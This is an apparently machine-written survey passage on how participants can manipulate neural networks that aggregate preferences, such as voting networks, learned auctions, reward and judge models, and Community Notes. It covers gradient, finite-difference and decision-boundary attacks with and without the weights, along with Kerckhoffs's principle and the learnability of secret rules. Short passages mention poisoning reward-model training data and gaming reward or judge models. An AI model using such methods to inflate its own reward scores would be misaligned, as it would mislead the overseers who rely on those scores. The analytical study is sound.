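# White-box and black-box attacks on neural networks that aggregate preferences

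## Learned aggregators and what an attacker may know

A learned aggregator is a model with trained parameters that turns many people's reports into one result, such as a winner, a ranking, a score or a statement. Every election, auction or rating site needs a rule for doing this, and people traditionally wrote the rule themselves, such as counting first choices or selling to the highest bidder. For a learned aggregator, engineers instead pick a network and an objective, and training sets the weights, the numbers (often millions of them) that determine how reports become a result.

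Participants can try to improve the outcome for themselves by misreporting their views. This may be easier if the operator publishes the model's weights. Someone who has the weights can calculate which false report would benefit them most, while someone who lacks them must send trial inputs to the system, practise on a stand-in model, or guess. Operators who withhold the weights may hope that doing so protects the result. The degree of protection is an empirical question, and much of the relevant evidence comes from related fields such as image classification rather than from voting.

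### A network that picks a winner

*Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (Li, Shah and Giusti, 2026) uses a graph neural network (GNN), which works on points joined by lines, to aggregate votes. The network receives a table, called a profile, of the scores that voters give candidates. Each row is one voter's ballot, and each column is a candidate. The network treats voters and candidates as points and places each score on the line between a voter and a candidate. It produces one number for each candidate, and the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The operator can draw the winner at random with those probabilities or choose the most probable candidate.

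Voters can't write just anything on the ballot. Li and colleagues either hold every score within a fixed range or give each voter a fixed budget of points. Within those limits, a voter may still submit a row that doesn't match her real preferences, which voting theorists call manipulation. The word carries no charge of fraud: *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, a handbook chapter, uses it purely as a technical term for misreporting. Write $U_{ij}$ for how much voter $i$ really values candidate $j$, and $p(j \mid \sigma_i)$ for the chance that $j$ wins when voter $i$ submits ballot $\sigma_i$ and all the other rows stay the same. A self-interested voter looks for the permitted ballot that maximises

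$$\sum_j p(j \mid \sigma_i)\, U_{ij}.$$

A voter's regret is the difference between that maximum and what the honest ballot yields. If every voter had zero regret in every profile, nobody could gain by misreporting.

Suppose the network has learned to add up scores between 0 and 1, and three voters are choosing among X, Y and Z. One voter's honest scores are 1 for X, 0.7 for Y and 0 for Z, but she is considering misreporting her score for Y as 0.

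| | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: the other two voters' totals | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 | |
| Case A with her honest ballot | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Y |
| Case A with her misreport | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 | X |
| Case B: the other two voters' totals | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | |
| Case B with her honest ballot | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | Y |
| Case B with her misreport | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | Z |

The misreport gets her favourite elected instead of her second choice in case A, but gets her least favourite elected in case B. She knows the rule perfectly in both cases, and only the other voters' ballots differ.

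### The families of learned aggregator

The evidence on attacks comes from systems that differ quite a lot in what goes in and what comes out:

- Learned voting rules take in rankings or scores and return a winner or a probability for each candidate. Anil and Bao, in *Learning to Elect*, trained networks of this kind in 2021 on synthetic elections, and Li and colleagues build on that work.
- Learned auctions take in bids and return both an allocation (who gets what) and a payment for each bidder, usually from two linked networks, as An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe.
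- Reward models take in a piece of text, typically a chatbot's answer, and return a score for how much people would like it, which they have learned from human comparisons of answers.
- Judge models are language models that take in one or more texts and return a score or a preference in place of a human rater.
- Language models that write group statements take in participants' written opinions and return one text that is meant to win broad agreement.
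- Rating systems such as Community Notes, which attaches reader-written context to posts on X, take in users' ratings of proposed notes and return a decision on whether to show each note.

Community Notes uses a latent-factor model, which fits a few numbers for each rater and each note so that together they reproduce the ratings. It is included here because its parameters are learned from data, but it is not a deep network, so results about deep networks don't automatically apply to it.

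These systems also differ in when people's reports enter. A voting network or a learned auction normally has its weights fixed before anyone votes or bids, so a false ballot changes one input but doesn't change the model. Data poisoning, which means feeding false examples into training, changes the model itself and can affect every later decision. For a voting network, these are separate attacks by different people at different times. For a reward model, they can be the same act, because the annotators' comparisons are both the preferences being aggregated and the training data. This is also true of Community Notes, where the ratings determine the model's fitted numbers. An annotator can't use a false comparison to attack the finished weights, because they don't exist yet when she submits it. The writer of the text being evaluated can also attack a reward or judge model. This attacker isn't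 a voter, and wants a high score from a model that is already fixed.

### Gibbard's theorem

Misreporting is also a problem outside neural networks. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that almost every voting procedure is vulnerable to it, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently reached the same result for ranked ballots.

The theorem covers procedures in which the ballots alone determine a single outcome, with no element of chance, and voters may hold any preferences. The ballots can be rankings, scores or anything else. Suppose that at least three outcomes can occur and that no voter is a dictator, meaning someone who can secure any of the possible outcomes regardless of what the others do. Then some voter, with some set of preferences, has no ballot that is best however the others vote. An honest ballot must therefore sometimes give her a worse outcome than another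 ballot would.

Many learned voting rules return probabilities, so the version of the theorem that allows chance matters too. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved it for ranked ballots, and Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended it to any finite set of permitted ballots. The rules that voters cannot manipulate are lotteries over two kinds of procedure, one in which a single voter's ballot counts and one in which only two fixed candidates can win. Examples are drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice, and drawing two candidates at random and holding a majority vote between them. Gibbard regarded all such rules as grossly defective ways for a community to decide.

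Li and colleagues built their network to treat all voters alike and all candidates alike. With two or more voters, equal treatment of voters rules out a dictator. Equal treatment of candidates means that any of them can win under some profile, provided the network responds to the ballots at all. So if there are three or more candidates and the most probable one is declared the winner, neither exemption from the impossibility results applies, and the rule must be manipulable. If the operator draws lots instead, the network could escape manipulability only by learning something like the draws from a hat, and there is little reason to expect that from training for voters' overall welfare. Li and colleagues cite the impossibility results and aim for resilience to strategic voters rather than immunity.

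A neural network does not automatically treat voters equally. Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, trained several common architectures to imitate known voting rules and found marked violations of voter equality despite high accuracy. In such a network, the same ballot can count differently depending on its place in the table. This is unfair but well short of dictatorship, so the theorem still applies.

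The theorem does not cover auctions, because it requires that voters may have any preferences, whereas auction theory assumes that bidders value goods and prefer to pay less. That restriction makes truthful auctions possible. An and Du note that a single-item auction is truthful if raising a bid never loses the item and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. A learned auction with zero regret can therefore exist, but training may not have reached one. Reward models, statement writers and rating systems return scores or texts, so the theorem applies to them only where that output settles a choice among three or more options.

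Under Gibbard's definition, a scheme is manipulable if there is a logically possible situation in which someone gains by misrepresenting her preferences, regardless of what she knows. Keeping a network's weights secret does not change how it maps profiles to outcomes, so every profile in which a voter gains by misreporting is still there. Secrecy can only make those profiles harder to find. Gibbard's theorem also does not establish how common they are or how much a voter stands to gain, since a rule with even one manipulable profile in a billion counts as manipulable.

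### What an operator can publish or withhold

"Keeping the model secret" can mean several different things, and an operator can decide on each of them separately:

- The architecture, meaning the layout of the network. On its own it doesn't reveal which ballot pays, but it tells an attacker what kind of stand-in to build.
- The weights. Anil and Bao gave each of their voting networks roughly 10 million. Together with the architecture, they let a participant run the model privately as often as she likes and compute gradients, which measure how far the output moves when one entry on the ballot changes slightly.
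- The training data. Anil and Bao drew their elections from a probability distribution that they describe in full, so anyone can generate more.
- The training method, including the objective. Sometimes this gives away nearly everything. Anil and Bao's best networks picked the same winner as the Borda count (points according to rank) in 99% of test elections. A participant who knew that Borda was the target could work out her ballot with the Borda formula and never need the weights.
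- The randomness, if the operator draws lots. In Gibbard's results with chance, the voter knows the probabilities but not the draw, so hiding the draw alone doesn't make a rule safe.
- Query access: whether participants may submit trial profiles, how many, and whether the reply contains the numerical output (a score query) or only the final decision (a decision query).
- The other participants' ballots.

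In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term this way, and their white-box attacker knows the distribution of any random draws but not the draws themselves. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that black-box attackers vary widely in their access. They may have a limited number of queries, may get back probabilities or only the decision, and may or may not have the training data. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the attack on a surrogate model that she holds, then uses it on the target. Knowing the target's architecture, data or objective, or having its answers to queries, helps her build a good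 surrogate.

These terms come from research on classifiers, and they leave out the last item on the list. Someone who attacks an image classifier controls the whole input, whereas a voter controls only one row of the table and may have every weight without knowing whether she is in case A or case B above. A voter without the weights may still do rather well with a decent opinion poll and a rough idea of the rule. Li and colleagues train a second network to vote strategically, and they vary its information from every voter's true preferences to only the voter's own. Fairly coarse information may be enough. Hornischer and Terzopoulou describe experiments by Holliday and colleagues, with up to 6 candidates and 21 voters, in which sufficiently large networks learned to manipulate every voting rule tested while knowing only which candidate beats which in head-to-head majorities, though some rules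 were more resistant than others. The rules were all public, so these experiments isolate the value of knowing about the ballots and provide little evidence about the value of knowing the weights.

### Adversarial examples and strategic ballots

Much of what researchers know about white-box and black-box attacks concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. In the usual formal version, an attacker starts from a natural input $x$ and looks for an $x'$ that the model gets wrong, subject to $\mathcal{D}(x, x') \le \epsilon$, where $\mathcal{D}$ measures the size of the change and $\epsilon$ is a small limit. For example, a classifier may label a slightly altered photograph of a cat "dog" even though it still looks like a cat to a person.

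A strategic ballot needn't meet either condition. It can differ from the honest ballot as much as the voting rules permit, and the voter in the example cut Y from 0.7 to 0. The model also needn't make a mistake. X was the correct winner given the ballots the model received in case A, and the attack succeeds because it leaves the voter better off. Carlini and colleagues mention a security problem closer to voting, malware detection, where the attacker may change a program as much as she likes so long as it still does its harmful job.

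A network that withstands small changes to its input may still be vulnerable to large changes that leave the ballot valid. The amount of searching an attack requires doesn't carry over directly from image classifiers either. A score ballot over ten candidates contains ten numbers, while an image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of tiny photographs, contains 3,072, so an attacker without gradients has far less to search through on the ballot. Learned aggregators can be vulnerable to both small and large changes. A trained voting network may have inputs where a tiny change in one score flips the winner when no sensible rule would. Better training might remove those flaws, but it can't remove strategic ballots in general.

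### Kerckhoffs's principle

The standard position in computer security is that a defence should not depend on hiding how it works. It goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who set out six requirements for military ciphers in 1883. The famous one is that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. Another is that the keys should be easy to change. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) reads the two together as general advice that a system should have few secrets, and that these should be easy to replace, because every secret is a potential point of failure. Claude Shannon stated the principle as "the enemy knows the system".

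Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning. They argue that a defender may keep something secret if she can readily generate a new secret after a leak and if attackers can't extract it by querying the system. Weights seem to do poorly on the first condition. Someone who steals a cipher key learns nothing about the next key, but an operator who retrains a voting network towards the same objective gets different weights that implement nearly the same rule. Ballots that benefited an attacker before will probably still do so. Experiments have to settle whether attackers can extract the weights through queries.

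Testing with full knowledge is also better methodology, because resistance to a white-box attacker implies resistance to a black-box one. The reverse doesn't hold, since a weak attack can fail against an unsafe system. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a model that fails on one in a billion inputs, where a million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. In the best-known demonstration, Athalye and colleagues examined nine published defences for image classifiers in 2018. Seven looked strong because they made gradients useless to standard attacks. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially by approximating the gradients in other ways. The designers hadn't hidden any weights, so this isn't direct evidence about secrecy, but it shows how easily a tester can mistake a failed search for safety. Withheld weights can cause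 the same mistake because they also make the search harder.

Still, an obstacle to attackers can be worth having. Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, compared the security researchers' cliché that there is no security through obscurity with the military one that loose lips sink ships, and asked when each holds. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), one factor in his model is how much an attacker learns from each attack. This varies widely among aggregators. A club's yearly election of a chair reveals one result, while a rating site may reveal thousands of decisions a day.

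Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, disputes Kerckhoffs's principle more directly. He observes that modern cryptography assumes attackers have limited computing power, yet treats them as omnipotent programmers who will find any attack that exists. Real attackers need time and skill to devise an attack. Pavlovic also argues that attackers inside a system must cover every trace, because the defender needs only one to recognise them. A participant without the weights has to learn by sending queries or casting ballots, both of which the operator can log, whereas a participant with published weights can do the same search unobserved. This seems a real advantage of withholding the weights, though probably a smaller one for voting than for break-ins, because a strategic ballot is permitted and may look just like a sincere one.

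Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that the intuition behind secrecy is "not wrong" but offer a formal model that favors openness. In their model, closed systems take more effort to examine, and people who exploit flaws generally gain more from finding one than people who report them. The extra effort therefore deters more of the people who would report flaws. With enough people searching, a closed system is more likely than an open one to have its flaws found first by someone who will exploit them. The proof assumes that examining an open system takes no effort for at least some of the well-meaning searchers. It also assumes that reporting a flaw leads to a repair, which is only partly true of learned aggregators. If someone reports that a voting network behaves oddly on certain inputs, the operator can retrain it to remove the behavior. But if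 someone reports that a voter gained by ranking her second choice last, there may be nothing to fix, because any acceptable replacement rule will also have profiles where a voter can gain by misreporting her preferences.

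## How an attacker finds a profitable ballot with and without the weights

Gibbard's theorem guarantees that some voter in some profile can gain by misreporting, but it doesn't identify which ballot she should submit. She has to search the permitted ballots for the one with the highest expected utility. Access to the weights makes the search easier, and how much easier depends mostly on the kind of ballot.

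### Following the gradient

An aggregator small enough to work by hand shows the method. Three candidates, A, B and C, are standing, and each voter gives each of them a score between 0 and 1. The aggregator adds up the scores, doubles the totals and applies softmax, so a candidate with total $T_j$ wins with probability

$$p_j = \frac{e^{2T_j}}{e^{2T_A}+e^{2T_B}+e^{2T_C}}.$$

The other voters' ballots add up to 1.0 for A, 2.0 for B and 2.2 for C. The remaining voter values A at 1, B at 0.8 and C at 0. If she writes those values on her ballot, the totals become 2.0, 2.8 and 2.2, and the candidates' chances are about 0.134, 0.665 and 0.200. Her expected utility $U$, the sum of her values weighted by those chances, is 0.667.

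To look for a better ballot, she works out how fast $U$ changes as she changes each score. Raising her score $\sigma_k$ for candidate $k$ increases that candidate's chance at the rate $2p_k(1-p_k)$ and reduces every other candidate's chance at the rate $2p_jp_k$. Multiplying these rates by her values $u_j$ and adding them up gives

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial \sigma_k} = 2p_k\,(u_k - U).$$

At the honest ballot, the three slopes are about 0.090, 0.178 and −0.267, so she should raise any candidate she values above 0.667, her current expected utility, and lower any she values below it. B isn't her favourite, but she prefers B to the lottery she faces, and B has the best chance of keeping C out.

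Adding the gradient to her ballot gives (1.090, 0.978, −0.267), which isn't a permitted ballot. She projects it, or replaces it with the nearest permitted ballot, by lowering scores above 1 to 1 and raising scores below 0 to 0. The result, (1, 0.978, 0), has utility 0.696. A second step takes her to (1, 1, 0), with utility 0.699, and further steps don't change it. With this aggregator, $U$ either always rises or always falls as one score increases, so some ballot made up only of 0s and 1s must be best. None of the eight such ballots has higher utility than (1, 1, 0), so her regret in this profile is about 0.033.

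A trained network has no formula this simple, but software can compute the same slopes by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the layers. One backward pass gives the slope for every entry on the ballot, however many there are. Li and colleagues train their strategic voters this way. They freeze the voting network's weights, block the gradients that lead to other voters' ballots, and rescale the output to keep it within the permitted range.

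Designers of learned auctions run the same attack on their own systems. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) introduced a learned auction called RegretNet. Its training procedure uses gradient ascent to find bids that raise each bidder's utility (the value of what she receives minus what she pays) while holding the other bids fixed, then adjusts the weights so that she gains less from those misreports. *Auction Learning as a Two-Player Game* (Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg, 2020) replaces the repeated search with a second network that learns to predict the best misreport from the bidders' valuations. A bidder with the weights could presumably train such a network before the auction and then compute her misreport almost instantly.

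### Measuring the slopes with score queries

A voter without the weights can't run backpropagation, but she can measure the same slopes if the operator answers score queries. She submits her honest ballot as a trial, works out her utility from the probabilities that come back, then changes one score slightly and tries again. This is the method of finite differences:

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial \sigma_k} \approx \frac{U(\sigma + h e_k) - U(\sigma)}{h},$$

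where $h$ is a small number and $e_k$ means that only the $k$th score changes. With three candidates she needs four queries, one for the honest ballot and one for each changed score. If $h$ is 0.01, and she lowers A instead of raising it because A already has the maximum, her estimates are 0.089, 0.177 and −0.269. These are close enough to the true slopes that she takes the same two steps as before and reaches (1, 1, 0) after eight queries.

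The operator could make the replies less precise. If the system rounded each probability to two decimal places, the same four queries would give slopes of 0, 0 and −0.8, which are useless for B. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) proposes adding randomness to the output to defeat this kind of estimate. Such defences probably protect ballots less than images, because a voter can make large changes. She can try (1, 1, 0), and the rounded replies still put it at 0.700, against 0.666 for the honest ballot.

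Attackers who face larger inputs often use random directions instead. The attacker draws a list of random numbers $u$, one for each entry, moves the whole input a small distance $\mu$ along it, and computes

$$g = \frac{U(\sigma + \mu u) - U(\sigma)}{\mu}\,u.$$

*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) presents this estimator as the standard tool of query-based attacks. An estimate from a single draw can be badly wrong. If our voter draws (−1, 1, 1), her utility falls at a rate of 0.179 along that line, and the estimate becomes (0.179, −0.179, −0.179), which has the wrong sign for B. The errors shrink as she averages over more draws. In this example, the estimates from the four directions (1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) average to the true gradient when $\mu$ is tiny. That takes five queries, one more than finite differences, so random directions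 don't help her with three candidates. They help on a large input because the attacker can start changing it after a few rough estimates, without first measuring every entry.

### When only the winner comes back

She learns much less from decision queries, which return only the most probable candidate. Every ballot close to her honest one returns B, so all the measured differences are zero. She can learn something only at the boundary where the winner changes, which in this example is where her score for B exceeds her score for C by 0.2.

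Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, built an attack on image classifiers around such boundaries. The attacker starts with one input that gets the decision she wants and one that doesn't, and keeps testing the halfway point until she has located the boundary between them. From there she takes $N$ small random steps of size $\delta$. She records $\phi = 1$ for each step that lands on the side she wants and $\phi = -1$ for each that doesn't, and averages the directions with those signs:

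$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{b=1}^{N}\phi(\sigma+\delta u_b)\,u_b.$$

Around the ballot (0.5, 0.5, 0.3), steps that raise B relative to C elect B and the rest elect C. The average therefore points towards raising B and lowering C, with roughly no change to A. The voter moves in that direction, finds the boundary again and repeats. The original attack uses this process to find an altered image as close as possible to the starting image. A voter doesn't need her ballot to stay close to her original one, so she could stop at the first ballot that gets her a better winner.

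If the operator always elects the most probable candidate, our voter has no profitable ballot, because B wins with her honest ballot and no permitted ballot elects A. If the operator draws the winner by lot and each trial returns one such draw, she can gain, but she learns very little from a single trial. The ballots (1, 0.8, 0) and (1, 1, 0) differ by 0.033 in average utility, while the utility of individual draws typically varies by about 0.3. She would need around 760 trials of each ballot before the expected difference was twice its standard error. With score queries, she can compare the two ballots in two trials. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts the boundary method to classifiers that give randomized answers, so this kind of attack is still possible under randomness, but it takes more queries.

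### Ballots short enough to try one by one

A ranked ballot can only change in discrete steps, since a voter can swap two candidates but can't move one up by 0.01. If there are few candidates, she doesn't need a gradient. Five candidates can be ranked in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, so she can try every ballot and keep the one that gives her the best outcome. This search is guaranteed to find the best ballot for the profile she tested, while gradient methods generally offer no such guarantee.

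The number of possible rankings grows quickly, from 40,320 with eight candidates to 3,628,800 with ten. Someone with the weights of a modest voting network could probably still test every ten-candidate ranking on an ordinary computer. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright mention that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, testing every ranking would take about 34 hours.

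The number of score ballots or bids that an attacker must try in an exhaustive search grows even faster. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) divided the bid for each item into 1,000 levels, which makes a million possible bids for two items and $10^{30}$ for ten. With one bidder and two items, an exhaustive search over 10,000 test profiles took 10.5 hours, and with ten items it was infeasible.

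### Cost and the size of the input

Estimating a gradient takes far fewer queries than trying everything, but the number still grows with the number of entries the attacker controls. One-sided differences take one query per entry, plus one. Two-sided differences, which test a small increase and a small decrease of each entry, are more accurate and take two queries per entry. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives totals of 120,001 and 240,000 queries for an image with 120,000 entries.

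| Input | Entries | Queries for one gradient, one-sided | Queries for one gradient, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score ballot, 3 candidates | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Score ballot, 10 candidates | 10 | 11 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 3,073 | 6,144 |
| Image for the Inception-v3 classifier | 268,203 | 268,204 | 536,406 |

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) give the last figure in *ZOO*. They considered that many queries per step prohibitive, since an attack may need hundreds of steps, so they updated only a few pixels at a time, starting with the important ones. At 1,800 requests a minute, estimating one two-sided gradient would take about five hours for the image and less than a second for a ten-candidate ballot. A rate limit that seriously slows an attack on an image classifier may therefore do nothing to protect an election.

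If a ballot is an essay of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an attacker can change a single token in about 50 million ways. Gradients are less useful here, even to an attacker who has the weights, because a token can't be changed slightly. Language models convert each token into a list of numbers, and backpropagation can compute which way to move those numbers to raise the score. But the new numbers usually don't match any token, and the nearest match may be far from them. The gradient is only reliable for small changes, so swapping in that token may raise or lower the score. In practice, the attacker can use the gradient to shortlist replacements, but still has to run the model on each one to see which work.

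*Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) developed a version of the random-direction estimate for discrete text, but concluded that simple heuristics suffice for attacks on text. The weights still help, because they let an attacker shortlist promising changes and so need fewer trials. The advantage is less clear-cut than with images, where the attacker can make the change that each gradient indicates.

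### Searches that stop too early

Following the gradient can lead to a ballot that is better than any similar ballot but not the best overall, depending on where the search starts. This can happen even with the three-candidate aggregator. Suppose each voter may divide up to 1.8 points among the candidates however she likes. Our voter's honest ballot uses all 1.8. At that ballot, the gradient favours B over A, and the search ends with all her points on B, for a utility of 0.769. A search from (1.5, 0.3, 0) ends with all her points on A, for a utility of 0.773. Each search stops where it does because every small change would lower her utility.

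The loss here is trivial, but it can be large in a trained network. Dütting and colleagues warn that their optimisation is not guaranteed to find the best solution. To measure regret, they ran 2,000 search steps from each of 1,000 random misreports and kept the best result. Some later designers searched less thoroughly, and RegretFormer's used a single random start. You and colleagues re-examined four auction networks, including RegretFormer. With three bidders and ten items, each worth between 0 and 1 to a bidder, RegretFormer's regret was 0.005 under the original search settings, but You and colleagues found 0.366. RegretNet's regret in the same setting stayed at 0.0016.

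The improved search first tried 1,000 different bids for each item, without using gradients, while keeping the bidder's other bids honest. It then used the best bids as starting points for gradient ascent. On ALGnet, the auction network that Rahme and colleagues designed, this took 1.2 hours with five bidders and ten items, and matched the result of a brute-force gradient search that took 217 hours.

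For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, the gradient-free search for the best change to a single item's bid gained 0.0022 on average, out of a total regret of about 0.0047. A bidder who could only send score queries could therefore have captured nearly half of the available gain without estimating a gradient, using about 10,000 queries per profile. That is a lot of queries for a live auction, but not for a bidder running their own copy of the network.

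### Gradients and private trials

Publishing the weights gives a participant both gradients and unlimited private trials. An operator could provide the trials without the gradients by running a free service for testing ballots that keeps no logs and sets no limits.

For a short ballot, trials seem to matter much more than gradients. Eleven score queries replace the gradient for ten candidates, and 120 trials cover every ranking of five. For text, gradients help the attacker choose what to try, but many trials are still needed. Gradients save the most trials on inputs with many continuous entries, such as images. Carlini and colleagues tell researchers to expect gradient-free attacks to almost always do worse than gradient-based ones. That advice is sound for the classifiers they have in mind, but it doesn't estimate how much a voter loses by not having the weights.

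If this is right, withholding the weights does little to protect short ballots when the operator still allows many trials. Strict limits on trials would protect them more. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright point out that a system can treat many similar queries within a short time as a sign of fraud, and finite differences produce that pattern. A voter who tries a few quite different ballots would be harder to spot, and a few may be enough when there are three candidates.

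### Guessing the other ballots

Every calculation so far assumes that the voter knows the other voters' totals. She can't get these from the weights, or from a trial service in which she fills in the whole profile herself. Suppose the others' totals are actually 2.0 for A, 2.0 for B and 1.0 for C. Her honest ballot then yields 0.910, and the slope for B is −0.087 instead of 0.178. The ballot (1, 1, 0), which was best before, yields 0.892, which is worse than her honest ballot. The best ballot is now (1, 0, 0), which yields 0.961.

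A sensible attacker therefore makes many guesses at the other ballots and looks for the ballot with the highest average utility across those guesses. If our voter thinks the two cases are equally likely, (1, 1, 0) still beats the honest ballot, but its average utility is only 0.007 higher. Because she is uncertain about the other voters, she expects to gain less than a quarter of what she would have gained in the first case.

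Private trials are also most useful when the attacker averages over guessed profiles. With 1,000 guessed profiles, finite differences take 4,000 queries per step on a three-candidate ballot, and trying all 120 rankings of five candidates takes 120,000. An attacker with the weights can run these trials with almost no effort, but even a fairly loose query limit could stop an attacker without them.

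The regret figures for auctions leave out this difficulty, because the search for the best misreport uses everyone else's actual bids, which a real bidder in a sealed auction wouldn't know. Regret is therefore an upper limit on what she can expect to gain. An operator can remove the difficulty for voters by letting them preview the result against the real ballots, for example by showing a running tally and allowing them to revise their votes. A voter learns about the model and the other ballots together from each preview, so she no longer has to guess. For a short ballot, a few previews could help her more than the weights would.

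### Where withholding protects most

Withholding the weights should protect most when a participant has no other way to learn how the model behaves. An example would be a network that decides a single vote and never runs again. Its operator answers no queries, so the voter is in what Chen, Zhang and colleagues call the "no-box" setting. The operator trained the network on data outsiders can't reproduce, such as a committee's confidential past decisions, and keeps all the ballots secret. The voter can't measure slopes, try out ballots or learn from earlier results. She can train a surrogate and develop an attack on it, but without similar data she has little reason to expect the attack to work on the real network.

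Without access to the model, she can still reason about what any sensible rule would do. If she assumes that higher scores help a candidate and believes that the real contest is between B and C, she will give B the full score. In the worked example, that gets her the entire gain of 0.033. It works because the aggregator adds up the scores, and it could easily fail with a rule that has a different objective. Li and colleagues discuss a network trained to maximise the welfare of the worst-off voter. Under that rule, a voter may do best by giving her favourite the maximum and everyone else 0, because a single very low score can make a candidate lose. Our voter would then want to give B a 0 instead of a 1, so she needs to know the objective to choose between them.

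So even in this most favourable case, the secrecy of the weights probably accounts for only part of the protection. Hiding the objective makes it hard for the voter to know which general strategy to use, and hiding the ballots makes it hard for her to know which candidates are in contention. With the weights, she would also learn how this particular network departs from any simple rule, including regions where a strange ballot benefits her unusually well. She can't find those regions by reasoning about sensible rules, and they could matter a good deal in a badly trained network.

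## What theory says about keeping the rule secret

An operator who answers no queries still has to announce results, and a voter can use past results to work out the rule. Theorists have studied this problem and several related ones, mostly without neural networks in mind.

### Learning a rule from past elections

In *The learnability of voting rules*, Procaccia, Zohar and colleagues (2009) asked how many examples it takes to learn a voting rule. They imagined a designer who can name the right winner for any profile but can't write down her rule, and a program that reconstructs the rule from her choices. A voter trying to infer a secret rule from a record of past elections faces much the same task.

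The analysis uses a standard framework called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. Profiles come from a fixed distribution, and the learner sees a sample of them, each with its winner under the hidden rule. She knows which family the hidden rule belongs to and picks a rule from it. She succeeds if, with high probability, her rule agrees with the hidden one on all but a small fraction $\epsilon$ of new profiles.

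One family is the scoring rules, which give a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot. With four candidates, plurality gives (1, 0, 0, 0) and the Borda count is equivalent to (1, 2/3, 1/3, 0). Suppose the hidden rule gives (1, $a$, $b$, 0), where $1 \ge a \ge b \ge 0$, and a voter has seen three elections:

| Ballots | Points | Winner | What she learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × ABCD, 2 × BCDA | A: 3, B: 2 + 3a, C: 2a + 3b, D: 2b | B | a ≥ 1/3 |
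| 2 × ACBD, 1 × BCDA | A: 2, B: 1 + 2b, C: 3a, D: b | A | a ≤ 2/3, b ≤ 1/2 |
| 3 × BCDA, 4 × ADBC | A: 4, B: 3 + 4b, C: 3a, D: 4a + 3b | B | b ≥ 1/4 |

The winner must have at least as many points as each loser, so every election gives three linear inequalities, though some are redundant. These three elections rule out plurality and about 86% of the pairs $(a, b)$ that were possible at the start, but they don't rule out Borda.

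She may not need to learn the exact rule. Suppose that in the next election she prefers A to B to C to D, and the other ballots are ABDC, BACD and BCAD. If she votes honestly, A gets $2 + a + b$ points and B gets $2 + 2a$, so B wins if $a > b$. If she votes ACDB instead, B drops to $2 + a$ and A wins, provided $b > 0$. The misreport therefore works for every remaining pair with $a > b > 0$.

The inequalities depend only on how many voters put each candidate in each place, so published tallies would work as well as the ballots. For any number of candidates, linear programming, a standard method, finds a scoring rule that fits all the results. Procaccia and colleagues also showed that the family's dimension lies between $m-3$ and $m$ for $m$ candidates. This dimension measures the family's richness and governs how many examples a learner needs.

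They conclude that scoring rules are efficiently learnable, but the guarantee may require many elections. With four candidates and five voters, their general formula gives 95% agreement with 95% confidence after about 1,700 elections. The formula has to cover the least helpful distribution of profiles, and the example suggests that a voter would often need far fewer elections. Still, the theorem is of little use to voters who see only one result a year.

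Other families are much harder to learn. A voting tree is a knockout tournament in which candidates meet in pairs and the majority's choice advances, and a candidate may enter at several points. Procaccia and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed to learn trees of unlimited size grows exponentially with the number of candidates. With 42 candidates, their construction implies that any learner needs at least 1.3 million elections to guarantee 95% agreement, even with a one-in-five chance of failure allowed. If the tree has a limited number of entry points, far fewer examples are enough, but finding a tree that fits them is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that always works. *The Complexity of Learning Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2021) reports that, for a family of rules that elect committees, a modest number of examples also contains enough information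 to learn the rule, but there is strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can do so.

A voter only has to learn the rule that the network ended up with, even if its 10 million weights could represent a huge family of others. Anil and Bao cite a 2015 proof by Boutilier and colleagues that some scoring rule maximises average total welfare whenever the distribution of voters' utilities treats all candidates alike. A voter who knows that the operator trained the network for total welfare therefore has good reason to try scoring rules first. If the network doesn't use a scoring rule, she will probably find out, because after enough elections no scoring rule will fit the results.

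By contrast, Procaccia and colleagues also show that when there are many voters and candidates, almost no voting rule agrees with any scoring rule on much more than half of all profiles. But this result counts every possible way of assigning winners to profiles, and nearly all of these are arbitrary lists that nobody would train a network to produce. A network trained to help the worst-off voter probably lies somewhere between those lists and Borda, and the theorems don't establish how hard it would be to learn.

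### How often a random misreport pays

Knowing the rule helps a voter only if she can find a misreport that gets her a better outcome. Gibbard's theorem guarantees that at least one such misreport exists, and later theorems put a lower limit on how many there are.

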